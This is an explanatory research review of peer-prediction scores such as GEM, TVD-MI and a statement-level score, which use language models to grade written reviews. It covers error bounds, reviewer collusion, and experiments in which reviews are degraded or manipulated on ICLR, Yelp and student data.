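An ε of 0.5 is optimistic for all but very short texts, because the errors for each token add up under the chain rule. Suppose the predictor's error is 0.1 per token, meaning it typically gives the next token a probability about 10% too low. Over a peer report of 200 tokens, the total error is 20.

The measured differences between good and bad reports are often smaller than an error of 20 in the score. When Lu and colleagues used GPPM to score ICLR reviews rewritten as lists, replacing a review with one of a different paper lowered the score by 20.8 on average. Deleting every other sentence lowered it by 5.1, and substituting a review by GPT-4 lowered it by 2.9. These comparisons are rough because the scores themselves come from an imperfect predictor.

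Nobody has measured ε directly, but the average GEM scores for Claude 3 Opus, 60.9 with the small predictor and 25.8 with the large one, give some indication of its size. An error in the probability of the peer report without the candidate report raises GEM, while an error in the probability with it lowers GEM. For the averages to differ by 35, either the small predictor's error without the candidate report or the large predictor's error with it must be at least 17. Only the error with the candidate report affects incentives, and we can't tell from these averages which of the two errors is that large.

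A large error does less damage than the bound suggests, because errors common to all reports cancel. If the predictor gives the peer's phrasing a probability that is 20 points too low whatever the report contains, every possible report loses the same 20 points, and the honest one still scores highest. A careful reader's gain from altering her report is exactly the predictor's error with the honest report minus its error with the altered one. The bound of ε is the worst case, in which the altered report removes the error completely.

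To exploit an error, a reviewer has to know something about peer reports that the predictor doesn't. If the predictor underestimates how often reviewers ask for more baselines (older methods to compare the new one with), anyone who adds such a request to her report may correct the forecast and gain points, whether or not the paper lacks baselines. She doesn't need to read the paper, because she gains the points from what she knows about reviewers. An error of 20 is therefore the most a reviewer could gain on average by exploiting it, and experiments are needed to measure how much of that a real manipulation recovers.

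### When the other reviewer is not honest

All the guarantees for GPPM and GSPPM assume an honest and careful peer. If the peer is not careful, careful reading may not be worth the effort, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose the peer skims the paper and comments only on the writing. A careful reader's findings about the method and experiments earn her nothing unless they help predict those comments. In the example with costs, she would spend $8 more than a skimmer for the same score, so she does better by skimming when everyone else skims.

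Reviewers may even prefer this outcome. If two skimmers always agree on whether a paper is well written, and half of all papers are, their reports share 0.69 points of information. The careful verdicts in the two-valued example share only 0.066, because judging whether a paper is good is harder and people disagree about it. Lu and colleagues cite a similar result by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), who studied students grading each other's work. They found an equilibrium in which everyone takes a low-effort shortcut and no participant could be made better off without making another worse off.

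Reviewers who coordinate can score higher than honest ones without reading the paper. Suppose both reviewers in the two-valued example agree to say "good" every time. After each "good", the editor still forecasts a 0.68 probability that the other reviewer will say "good", so each scores ln 0.68 = −0.39, while two honest reviewers average −0.63. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, since saying "bad" when the other says "good" scores −1.14. The editor's probabilities are correct for honest reviewers, but she doesn't know that these two have agreed on their answers.

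If the editor found out that the two reviewers had planned their reports together, she would give "good" a probability of one. Under GPPM, this would reward the pair even more, because the logarithm of one is zero, the highest possible score. Under GEM, each reviewer's score would drop from 0.31 to zero, below the honest average of 0.066, because the editor could predict the peer report just as well without the candidate report. GEM's subtraction therefore matters when two reviewers plan their reports together, although it doesn't change a single reviewer's incentives.

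Drawing the peer at random from a large pool helps only while most of the pool is honest. Suppose a fraction q of the pool always says "good" and the rest are honest. A reviewer who has read a paper and thinks it is bad should expect her peer to say "good" with probability q + 0.32 · (1 − q). When q is above 0.26, this probability exceeds one half, and she does better by saying "good" as well.

Reviewers who coordinate can gain more when reports are written. With only two possible reports, a matching pair earns at most 0.31 under GEM if the editor forecasts as if both reviewers were honest. Suppose instead that two reviewers agree to submit the same odd sentence about every paper, such as a complaint that the third ablation ignores seasonal effects. The predictor might give this sentence a log probability of −40 on its own and −10 when the candidate report already contains it, because language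 models readily repeat text from the prompt. Each reviewer would earn 30 points under GEM, compared with 5 for careful and honest reviewers in the example with costs. These numbers are invented, but a longer or odder sentence can increase the gain.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Two reviewers who always write the same sentence share no information about the paper, so their true mutual information is zero. The 30 points arise because the predictor's −40 reflects how rarely ordinary reviewers write the sentence, even though this pair always writes it.

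The editor's existing defences are weak against such a pair. Preprocessing would keep the sentence because it looks like an ordinary criticism, and the abstract wouldn't make it more predictable. Subtracting agreement with a report on an unrelated paper (a negative reference) would cancel the gain if that report also contained the sentence, but not if the reviewers agreed on a rule that produces a different sentence for each paper, such as criticising whatever appears in the first table.

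Assigning reviewers anonymously and at random makes explicit agreements harder, but reviewers can follow a convention without talking to each other. For example, they can all comment on the writing because everyone does, or all submit reviews written by the same language model.

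## Can the model simply be asked whether two reviews match?

Token scoring requires a language model to estimate how likely a whole review is. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask the model an easier question, whether two reviews seem to be about the same paper. Their score, TVD-MI, works with any model that can answer in text. The final version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

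For each candidate report, the editor asks the model twice whether two reviews match, once comparing the report with a peer report on the same paper and once with a review of some other paper, the negative reference. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The score is the answer for the peer report minus that for the negative reference. The percentages below are invented.

| Candidate report | "Yes" with the peer report | "Yes" with an unrelated report | Average score |
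|---|---|---|---|
| Specific review | 90% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Generic review | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Fixed template | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The template scores zero on average even if the model is bad at the task, because its text is the same for every paper, so the peer report and the negative reference are equally likely to resemble it.

The answer that TVD-MI subtracts depends on the candidate report, unlike the term that GEM subtracts, so it affects the reviewer's incentives. Without the subtraction, she could earn the full score with a review vague enough to pass as a match for anything.

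### Why a yes or no is enough

TVD-MI stands for total variation distance mutual information. Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of the density ratio,

r(x, y) = P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ),

which is how many times likelier a pair of reports is than it would be if the reports were independent. The total-variation version adds up plain differences instead:

I_TV(X; Y) = ½ Σ | P(x, y) − P(x) P(y) |.

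For the two reviewers who each judge a paper correctly four times out of five, "good, good" and "bad, bad" each have probability 0.34, and the two clashing pairs each have probability 0.16. If the verdicts were independent, all four pairs would have probability 0.25. Each actual probability differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so I_TV is half of 4 × 0.09, or 0.18.

A critic is any rule that outputs yes or no for a pair of reports. Its average score is how often it outputs yes for matched pairs minus how often it does so for mismatched ones. Each possible pair that gets a yes therefore contributes P(x, y) − P(x) P(y) to the score, and the best critic outputs yes whenever this difference is positive and no otherwise. The differences sum to zero over all possible pairs, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The positive differences, which make up the best critic's score, therefore sum to half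 the total of the absolute differences, which is I_TV. In the example, the best critic outputs yes when the verdicts agree, which happens for 68% of matched pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, so its score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, as before.

The difference is positive when r is above 1, so the critic only has to determine whether r is above 1. Whether the candidate report makes the peer report twice as likely or a billion times as likely doesn't matter. By Bayes' rule, if two reviews have even odds beforehand of concerning the same paper, r is above 1 exactly when they are more likely to concern the same paper than different ones. Asking whether the two reviews are about the same paper can therefore replace the formula.

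Ordinary mutual information and total variation are both f-divergences, a family of measures that all obey the data-processing inequality. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) points out that total variation is the only f-divergence whose ideal critic gives bounded yes-or-no answers. For ordinary mutual information, the ideal critic must report 1 + log r, so the size of the ratio r matters again.

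### How much a reviewer can gain from the model's mistakes

A critic's average score cannot exceed I_TV, so a bad critic makes the average too low but never too high, while GEM's score has no such limit.

Altering a report without new access to the paper can't raise I_TV, and the average score can't exceed I_TV, so a reviewer who alters an honest report can gain at most the difference between I_TV and the honest report's average score. I_TV is always below 1, so if honest reviews average 0.7, padding or slanting them can add less than 0.3. This limit holds even if the model is inaccurate on padded or slanted text, but the 2ε bound for the wider family of scores requires accuracy on such text.

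The cap relies on negative references coming from the same pool of reviewers as peer reports. If a reviewer and her peer share a code that the rest of the pool doesn't use, the subtraction won't remove it. The cap also doesn't cover reviewers who go back to the paper only to make their reviews recognisable. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a reviewer could include as much detail about the paper as possible, useful or not, to increase the overlap with other reviews, though they did not test this.

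*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) compares a critic that the editor fixes in advance with one that she re-optimises for the reports she receives. Suppose one of our two reviewers always reports the opposite of what she saw. A fixed critic that counts agreeing verdicts as a match gives this reviewer 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. A re-optimised critic would treat disagreement as the sign of a matched pair and give her the full 0.18, so systematic lying lowers her score only if the critic is fixed in advance.

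It also weakens Robertson and Koyejo's claim that honest reporting is best whatever the peer does. The claim holds for I_TV itself, but if the critic is fixed and the peer reverses his verdicts, an honest reviewer gets −0.18 and would do better to reverse hers too. With a fixed critic, honesty is the best reply only to an honest peer, as in GPPM.

Asking the model whether two reviews discuss the same paper may not catch a reversed verdict, because two people who disagree about a paper are still discussing the same one. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts of ICLR reviews, and TVD-MI did not fall significantly.

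### When the match is too easy

A remark about symmetric functions may be enough to identify one paper among thousands. Once the model reliably matches the review to the peer report and not to the unrelated one, the score is 1, and the reviewer can't raise it by reading the paper more closely.

The formula has the same ceiling. If two reports always identify the same one of n equally likely papers, I_TV is 1 − 1/n, while ordinary mutual information is ln n. Going from 10 papers to 10,000 raises I_TV only from 0.9 to 0.9999, but raises ordinary mutual information from 2.3 to 9.2. Total variation is therefore good at separating uninformative reports from informative ones but poor at separating informative reports from very informative ones.

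Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini write reviews of 100 ICLR papers under different instructions and then answer the matching question. They prompted it to look for shared details, similar topics and overlaps that would be unlikely in reviews of different papers. The model could tell which paper a review was about almost as easily when the review was lazy as when it was careful. Reviews based on deliberately brief notes averaged 0.894, and those based on detailed, accurate notes averaged 0.901.

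The editor can make the question harder by choosing a negative reference that reviews a paper on the same subject, so that the model can't answer from the topic alone. If the negative reference reviews a random paper, a copy of the abstract should score close to 1, because it will look like a match for the peer report and unlike the other review. Xu and colleagues draw negative references from the same university class or the same topic in some of their datasets, but for ICLR they draw from all the papers. Even a close match in topic discounts a copied abstract less than the synopsis in GEM-S does, because two papers on one subject still have different abstracts.

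Robertson and Koyejo justify a measure with such a low ceiling partly with a theorem that limits how much information an estimator can certify from a given sample. The theorem applies to estimators that know nothing about the distribution and see only which reports recur and how they pair up. With N pairs, such an estimator can't reliably certify more than about ln(2kN²) points of ordinary mutual information, where 1/k is a small allowance for failure. With k = 20, certifying 20 points takes at least 3,500 pairs, and certifying 40 takes about 77 million. For total variation, the limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is close to the maximum even for small samples.

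These numbers make the theorem look like stronger support for TVD-MI than it is. A language model reads the wording of the reports and has learned from other text, so the limit doesn't apply directly to GEM. A high limit also doesn't mean that a particular critic will get near it. The theorem is a reason to try bounded measures, but experiments are needed to show whether they work better.

### One recipe with four choices

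GEM, GPPM's Judgment variant and TVD-MI look like unrelated inventions. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues describe each of them by four choices:

- The information measure is either ordinary mutual information or the total-variation version.
- The estimator is either direct or variational. A direct estimator works out the density ratio and puts it into the formula. A variational one compares a critic's output for a matched pair with its output for a mismatched pair.
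- The unit of text is the token, the statement or the whole report.
- The editor queries the model either by reading its token probabilities or by asking it a question.

| Score | Information measure | Estimator | Unit of text | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Ordinary | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GPPM-Judgment | Ordinary | Direct | Statement | Question |
| TVD-MI | Total variation | Variational | Whole report | Question |
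| New statement-level score | Total variation | Variational | Statement | Question |

Token probabilities can be used only with tokens, and questions can be used with statements or whole reports. These three pairings, combined with two measures and two estimators, give twelve possible scores. Nine of them, including the last one in the table, were new.

With exact density ratios, either estimator gives the right average for either measure, but some combinations give odd scores to individual reports, as the two-valued example shows. The direct estimator for total variation can score a pair with density ratio r at ½ |1 − 1/r|. Agreeing verdicts have r = 1.36 and score 0.13, while clashing ones have r = 0.64 and score 0.28. An honest reviewer averages 0.18, which is correct, but she scores higher when her peer contradicts her, so she could raise her average to 0.23 by reporting the opposite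 of what she saw. This may be why the question-based direct total-variation scores correlated negatively with human ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

Ordinary mutual information has trouble with the variational estimator, which scores a candidate at 1 + log r for the peer report minus r for the negative reference. Because the subtracted term has no logarithm, overestimating log r by 20 for an unrelated pair makes the ratio 485 million times too large, and the editor subtracts all of it from the score. With total variation, the same mistake can at worst change the model's answer from no to yes.

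### Checking one claim at a time

The new score keeps the question format of TVD-MI but splits the peer report and the negative references, which are unrelated reports, into separate claims. The editor asks the model whether the candidate report, which stays whole, supports each claim. The score is the share of the peer report's claims that the candidate report supports, minus the same share for claims from the unrelated reports.

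Suppose the peer review of the symmetric-functions paper contains four claims: the problem is too easy, simpler methods would do, the plots are hard to read and the paper is well written. A review of an unrelated paper also contains four: the dataset is too small, the baselines are out of date, a proof has a gap and the paper is well written. The specific reviewer, who cited a textbook exercise, supports the first two claims in the peer review and none in the unrelated review, so she scores 0.5. A reviewer who writes only that the paper is well written and interesting supports one claim in each review and scores 0.

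The candidate report now has to support what the peer said about the paper, so recognising the paper is no longer enough. A reversed verdict should also lower the score, since a review that praises the problem as hard doesn't support the claim that it is too easy.

Under Judgment, a reviewer can gain by listing many stock criticisms. Under the statement-level score, such criticisms also support claims in unrelated reviews, and subtracting that support removes the credit. Because this score uses a share instead of Judgment's sum, a peer who makes the same complaint three times doesn't triple the reward.

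A reviewer could still list thirty criticisms specific to this paper without losing points, right or wrong, because the score doesn't depend on whether the peer report supports her claims. Contradicting a claim in the peer report lowers her score no more than ignoring it, whereas Judgment subtracts points for a contradiction. Every claim also has the same weight, so supporting a complaint about the plots earns as much as supporting one about a fatal error.

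Splitting also loses information. A list of claims is a function of the original report, so by the data-processing inequality it can't share more information with the candidate report than the original did. The argument that connected the claims may disappear, such as the "because" when a peer writes that the experiments hardly matter because the result was already known. Xu and colleagues accept this loss because models tend to reason more reliably about single facts than about long passages, so the estimate may improve even though there is less shared information to estimate. Their results fit that explanation, since the statement-level score missed 3 of 37 degradations and TVD-MI missed 15.

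Partial credit probably helps too. Suppose a candidate report supports two of a peer's ten claims and none of the unrelated ones. It scores 0.2, which is far too low as an estimate of I_TV, because the two reports obviously concern the same paper and an ideal critic would give it 1. But 0.2 is more useful as a grade, because it separates this reviewer from one who supports five claims and gets 0.5. TVD-MI would give both reviewers 1.

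The statement-level score has a weaker guarantee. Manipulation can raise the score by at most the gap between the honest score and I_TV, and a lower honest score widens that gap. At an honest average of 0.2, the theory allows a gain of up to 0.8. The case for using this score therefore rests more on experiments than on the theorem behind it.

### Access, calls and noise

The scores differ in what the editor needs from the model and in how often she has to query it.

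| Score | Access | Work for one candidate report |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Token probabilities for text the model didn't write | Rewrite both reports, then run the peer report through the model with and without the candidate report |
| GPPM-Judgment | Text answers | Turn both reports into lists, then rate each line of the peer's list |
| TVD-MI | Text answers | One question for the peer report and one for each negative reference |
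| Statement-level score | Text answers | Split the peer report and each negative reference, then check every claim |

Xu and colleagues used one peer report and four negative references, so TVD-MI took five questions per candidate report. If each of the five reports contains ten claims, the statement-level score takes five calls to split the reports into claims and up to fifty to check them. The editor can reuse the split reports for other candidates but must repeat the checks for each one.

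The number of model calls grows faster when the editor wants to compare many reviewers with one another. Robertson and Koyejo had about 30 artificial reviewers per item and compared each with every other in both orders, which took up to 870 calls per item. In *Identity-Link IRT*, Robertson found that a reviewer's average score on an item is roughly the reviewer's ability minus the item's difficulty. The editor can therefore estimate abilities and difficulties from some of the scores and use them to predict the rest. For summaries of medical papers, the ranking of reviewers based on a third of the scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on all of them.

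A single yes or no is very noisy. Suppose again that the specific review gets a yes 90% of the time with its peer and 20% of the time with an unrelated report, and that the answers are independent. Its score on any one paper is 1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The generic review, which gets a yes 60% of the time in both cases, would score higher on about 8% of papers and tie on another 31%. Using four negative references lowers the specific review's standard deviation to 0.36. Adding more can't lower it below 0.3, because the answer for the single peer report also varies. The specific review's average score over 100 papers, with one negative reference each, has a standard deviation of 0.05.

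Xu and colleagues name three sources of randomness in the scores that rely on questions: the model's answers, how it splits a report into claims, and which negative references are drawn. They suggest repeating the questions, splitting each report several times, using more negative references and making extra calls for close cases. Repetition won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Changing the model is one way to check for such mistakes. When Robertson replaced GPT-4o-mini with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 100 medical summaries, the two models' rankings of 30 artificial writers had a correlation of 0.87. The models agreed less about which summaries were hard to score, with a correlation of 0.69.

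## Do the scores track the quality of a review?

The bounds for GPPM and GEM and the cap on TVD-MI limit what a reviewer can gain by misreporting, but they don't show that better reviews get higher scores in practice. Nobody has a set of reviews with known correct scores, so researchers check this indirectly. They make a review worse on purpose and see whether its score falls, or they have people grade reviews and see whether the scores rank the reviews in a similar order to the grades.

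### Removing content

Lu and colleagues ran the first of these tests. They drew a paper at random from 300 ICLR 2020 submissions, drew two of its reviews, and scored one (the candidate) against the other. They then degraded the candidate and scored it again against the same peer review. To degrade it, they swapped in a review of another item, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other line of the rewritten list of judgements. They repeated this procedure 500 times for ICLR. For Yelp, they made 1,000 draws from 1,000 restaurants.

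The table gives the results for GPPM with token scoring and preprocessing. The percentages are estimates from the mean and spread of the changes, which Lu and colleagues found to be roughly normally distributed.

| Degradation | Average fall, ICLR | Draws in which the score falls | Average fall, Yelp | Draws in which the score falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of another item | 20.8 | 84% | 5.0 | 68% |
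| Every other sentence deleted | 5.1 | 63% | 0.5 | 53% |
| Every other judgement deleted | 8.9 | 80% | 0.4 | 53% |

All six average falls in score are statistically significant, but on Yelp a review that has lost half its sentences scores lower only slightly more than half the time. With the Judgment version, this degradation did not lower scores significantly. Lu and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter, more varied and less standardized. They point out that scores that fall on average are enough to give reviewers an incentive, but measuring the quality of a single review requires the score to fall nearly every time.

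They also tested a version of peer prediction that used only the numerical ratings. Replacing a review with one of another ICLR paper lowered the ratings-only score by 0.34 standard deviations of the change, compared with 1.01 for the text-based score. The written reviews therefore contain much information that the ratings leave out.

A larger drop isn't always a better result, though. Without preprocessing, the same swap lowered the score by 1.75 standard deviations, and deleting sentences also had a larger effect. Lu and colleagues attribute these larger effects to reviewers' summaries of the paper, which count only in the raw score. But the raw score could not distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones, so an editor who chose between the raw and preprocessed scores by the swap and deletion tests alone would choose the wrong one.

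### Damage that a reader can see

In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues compared their scores with those of an LLM judge, a language model asked directly to grade a text. They used 300 papers from ICLR 2023, with one human review of each as the candidate report and two others as peer reports. Because the scores are on different scales, the paper reports the standardized mean difference, which is the average change in score divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores before and after.

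| Degradation | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Every other sentence deleted, then GPT-4o fills the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| New review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |

The judge penalizes deleted sentences most heavily, but much of the penalty seems to come from the broken text. When GPT-4o fills the gaps with plausible sentences, the judge's penalty shrinks by two thirds, although the reviewer's own points are still missing. GEM's shrinks by about a quarter and GEM-S's by half. Some shrinkage is reasonable, because GPT-4o may guess part of the missing content correctly.

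The result in the last row is harder to justify because the judge gave higher grades to reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone. The synopsis in GEM-S is meant to penalize such reviews more heavily, and GEM-S penalized them three times as much as GEM did.

Xu and colleagues repeated the first two tests on Yelp reviews of at least 1,000 characters, and GEM fell by 0.39 in the first and 0.24 in the second. These longer reviews are probably easier to predict than those in the 2024 test. When Xu and colleagues swapped in a review of a different restaurant, GEM fell by 0.52 and the judge's score by only 0.20.

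### Thirty-seven tests in 2026

In *Scoring Rules!*, the most complete comparison so far, Xu and colleagues applied up to six degradations to each of seven datasets. Three datasets contain reviews, one from ICLR 2026 and two from students reviewing each other's work. Two contain summaries, and two contain answers to questions, one of them medical. The new degradations cut a text to about a tenth of its length or reverse its verdict. A score fails a test if the degradation does not lower it significantly.

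The table splits the failures in two ways. "Surface reports" are fluent texts written from very little material, such as an abstract, or a headline and first paragraph. The last column covers ICLR 2026 and the smaller student set, the two datasets whose reference text is another reviewer's report. The other five datasets use a reference text that is treated as correct.

| Score | All 37 tests | 6 surface-report tests | 31 other tests | 12 tests with peer reports |
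|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Statement-level score | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The statement-level score did best, but it passed only one more test than the best judge, and neither failed any test outside the surface reports. Only 12 of the 37 tests are peer prediction in the strict sense. On those 12, the statement-level score, GEM and three of the four judges have numbers of failures that differ by at most one. The manipulation tests are therefore a stronger reason than these tests to prefer the scores to a good judge.

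TVD-MI is much less sensitive to missing content than to a review of the wrong paper. Swapping in a review of another ICLR paper lowered its score by 8.98 standard deviations, while deleting half the sentences lowered it by only 0.21. Half a review is still enough to identify the paper, so the model still outputs "yes". Cutting medical answers to a tenth of their length even raised TVD-MI by 0.34. Some of its other failures may be due to noise, because its confidence intervals are often wider than those of the statement-level score.

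The number of failures also doesn't show how serious each one is. GPT-4o-mini's six failures include both swap tests with peer reports, so it didn't significantly lower the scores of reviews written for the wrong paper. GEM's two failures outside the surface reports were both on question answering, where it didn't detect the cut to a tenth of the length.

### Fluent reports written from almost nothing

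Surface reports were hard to detect with any of the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them from the abstract of a paper, the opening of a news article or, for question answering, the question alone. They are on topic and well written, so they can't be identified by broken sentences or a wrong subject.

Replacing the original with a surface report should have lowered the scores, but it raised the judges' grades. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades rose by 0.28 on news summaries, 0.69 on general questions and 1.18 on medical questions, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 0.51 and 1.01 on the two sets of questions. None of the scores based on mutual information rose significantly, although each did not fall on at least three datasets.

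Xu and colleagues interpret this as judges rewarding plausible but shallow text. That interpretation depends on the surface reports being worse, which is doubtful for the medical questions. People normally answer a question from the question alone, and the original answers in this dataset were also generated automatically, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may have written better ones. The statement-level score did not fall significantly, which is consistent with this and gives no clear sign that content was lost. News summaries raise a similar problem, because journalists usually put the main facts in the first paragraph.

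Peer review is a fairer test, since a reviewer who has read only the abstract can't have checked the experiments. On ICLR 2026, the grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini barely changed (+0.05 and +0.03). GEM and TVD-MI also failed, and only the statement-level score fell significantly. GEM had passed a similar test on ICLR 2023, but the margin was small and almost disappeared (−0.08) when Xu and colleagues used a Llama model instead of GPT-4o for preprocessing. The 2026 comparison left out GEM-S, although it had done best on this kind of review.

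### Why reversing a verdict is a special case

The other degradations remove content, but reversing a verdict may not remove any. As in the two-valued example, a reviewer who always reverses her verdicts shares as much information with her peer as an honest one, because anyone who knows her habit can undo the reversal. If X is her honest report, σ(X) the reversed one and Y the peer report, the data-processing inequality holds in both directions, so

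I(σ(X); Y) = I(X; Y).

The same argument covers any reversible relabelling, such as translating the report into a private code, and it holds for the total-variation version of mutual information as well as the ordinary one. An exact measure of mutual information would fail this test even when working correctly.

A score can pass only if the predictor takes the words literally, as the editor in that example does when she assumes the reports are honest. A language model's predictions rest on the same assumption, because it was trained on text in which people who praise a method generally mean it.

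By contrast, the estimators in Robertson and Koyejo's theorem ignore the wording. They treat two samples as identical if they differ only in their labels, so they could never penalize a consistent reversal.

Taking verdicts literally is the right policy as long as most reviewers are honest. The editor's forecast for a "good" is then nearly correct across the pool, though the few reviewers who reverse their verdicts mislead her. If half of the reviewers reversed their verdicts and she couldn't tell which half, verdicts would agree 50% of the time, and she could learn nothing about one verdict from another.

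Reversing a review is also less tidy in practice than in the proof. Xu and colleagues had a language model reverse the overall verdict while keeping the structure and topical vocabulary. A reason such as "the result is already well known" can't easily become a reason for acceptance, so the reversed review probably loses some of the argument, and that loss might also lower its score.

On the larger set of student reviews, reversal lowered the statement-level score by 0.84, GEM by 0.39 and TVD-MI by 0.21. On the other two sets of reviews, the statement-level score and GEM also fell significantly, but TVD-MI, which measures only whether two reviews concern the same paper, hardly changed (−0.01 and −0.05). Three of the judges passed all three tests, and their grades fell by about one standard deviation on the larger student set.

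### Agreement with human graders

Degradation tests compare a review with a worse version of itself. An editor also needs to compare different people's reviews. The usual check for this is the rank correlation between the scores and human grades, which is 1 if both give the same order of reviews and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues tested the scores on about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a graduate course on machine learning. An instructor had graded the text of each review A, B or C. The correlation between the scores and these grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge.

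*Scoring Rules!* uses these student reviews again, adds three more datasets and tests newer judges.

| Score | Student reviews (534) | Student reviews (165) | News summaries (800) | Medical answers (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Statement-level score | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
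| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A judge has the highest correlation on each of the four datasets. On three of them, every judge that Xu and colleagues tried, including two that the table omits, beat every score based on mutual information. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both one of the judges and the model used for the statement-level score, so comparing the two holds the model fixed. On every dataset, its grades of the text agreed better with people than the score based on its answers about which claims the text supports.

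### How much weight the correlations can bear

The samples are small. With 165 graded reviews, the 95% confidence intervals for the 2025 correlations are roughly 0.30 to 0.55 for GEM, 0.35 to 0.59 for GEM-S and 0.42 to 0.64 for the judge. Even these are too narrow, because reviews of the same proposal are not fully independent. By the same rough calculation, the judges' lead over the best of the other scores in 2026 is clearly larger than chance only for the news summaries. But the judges came first on all four datasets, which is some evidence that their lead is real.

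The results also depend on details unrelated to the reviews. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model for preprocessing, GEM's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27. The statement-level score does much better than TVD-MI on one set of student reviews and worse on the other. Other researchers can't easily find out why, because neither set is public.

One instructor's grades are also an unreliable measure of quality. Suppose that two equally careful instructors' grades for the same reviews would correlate at 0.5. A perfect measure of what they are both trying to assess would then correlate with either one's grades at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Correlations near 0.5 would be much better results if the maximum were 0.71 rather than 1, but nobody can tell what the maximum is from a single instructor's grades.

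It is also unclear what the instructor rewarded when grading. The 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues included an older metric, BARTScore, whose precision version uses the probability of the candidate report given the peer report. This version's correlation with the grades was −0.51, so with its sign reversed it would have tracked the grades better than both GEM and GEM-S. The likely reason is length, since a longer text is usually less probable, and this score went up when Xu and colleagues deleted half the sentences. The instructor may therefore have given better grades to longer reviews, perhaps because they said more. If so, counting words might predict the grades about as well as estimating mutual information.

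An ideal grader would not rank reviews by mutual information. She would give credit for finding an important flaw even if no other reviewer had noticed it. She might also value a constructive tone or clear advice, which preprocessing largely removes. Robertson and Koyejo therefore interpret TVD-MI as a sign of how much information a report preserves, not as a universal measure of quality.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that a judge responds to the content. On the smaller set of student reviews, GPT-4o-mini's grades had a correlation of 0.53 with the instructor's, higher than GEM's. Yet on the same reviews it failed to penalize a review of a different proposal. A judge and a human grader can agree because both respond to length, effort or polish. This is harmless if reviewers aren't trying to raise their scores, but a reviewer who knows which features the judge rewards can supply them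 without reading the paper.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to peer prediction because it concerns single reviews. In the 2026 tests, a candidate's score normally depends on one reference text, while an editor who pays reviewers over many papers can average out the luck of which text each review is matched with. Suppose a score has a correlation of only 0.2 with the quality of a single review, a reviewer's quality is the same on every paper, and the errors are independent. Her average score over 20 papers would then have a correlation of 0.67 with her quality. Averaging would not remove errors that recur on every paper, such as a bonus for a certain style.

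## Can padding, paraphrase or slanted wording raise the score?

If a score favors a certain style, it does the most harm once reviewers know about it. Researchers test for this with manipulations, which are changes meant to raise a score without adding content about the item. Xu and colleagues used six in *Scoring Rules!*. The table shows each one applied to an invented line from a review, "The experiments support the main claim, but the gain is small."

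| Manipulation | The line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Filler | The same line, followed by "These comments aim to give a full and fair account of the work." |
| Rephrasing | "Although the gain is modest, the experiments bear out the central claim." |
| Positive slant | "The experiments support the main claim well, and the gain is encouraging." |
| Negative slant | "The experiments barely support the main claim, and the gain is negligible." |
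| Hedging | "The experiments may lend some support to the main claim, and there may be some gain." |
| Exaggeration | "The experiments prove the main claim beyond doubt, but the gain is worthless." |

The filler is the same for every review. A language model makes the other five changes by rewriting the whole review.

None of the six alterations requires rereading the paper, so by the data-processing inequality none can raise the true mutual information with the peer report. If the average score rises anyway, the estimate is either too low for the original review or too high for the altered one.

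The tests work like the degradation tests, except that a score fails if it rises significantly at the 5% level and passes otherwise.

### A first result that depended on the preprocessor

The GEM paper tested rephrasing and filler on the 300 ICLR 2023 reviews from its degradation tests. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 to rephrase each review. For the filler test, they added fixed, meaningless sentences to each section of a review, modelled on an earlier experiment in which meaningless text had also influenced human graders. The table shows the standardized mean differences.

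| Score | Rephrased by GPT-4o | Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o as judge | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| GEM, Llama preprocessing | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| GEM-S, Llama preprocessing | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.11 |

The first three rows are the paper's main result. All three manipulations raised the judge's grades, while GEM and GEM-S fell slightly each time.

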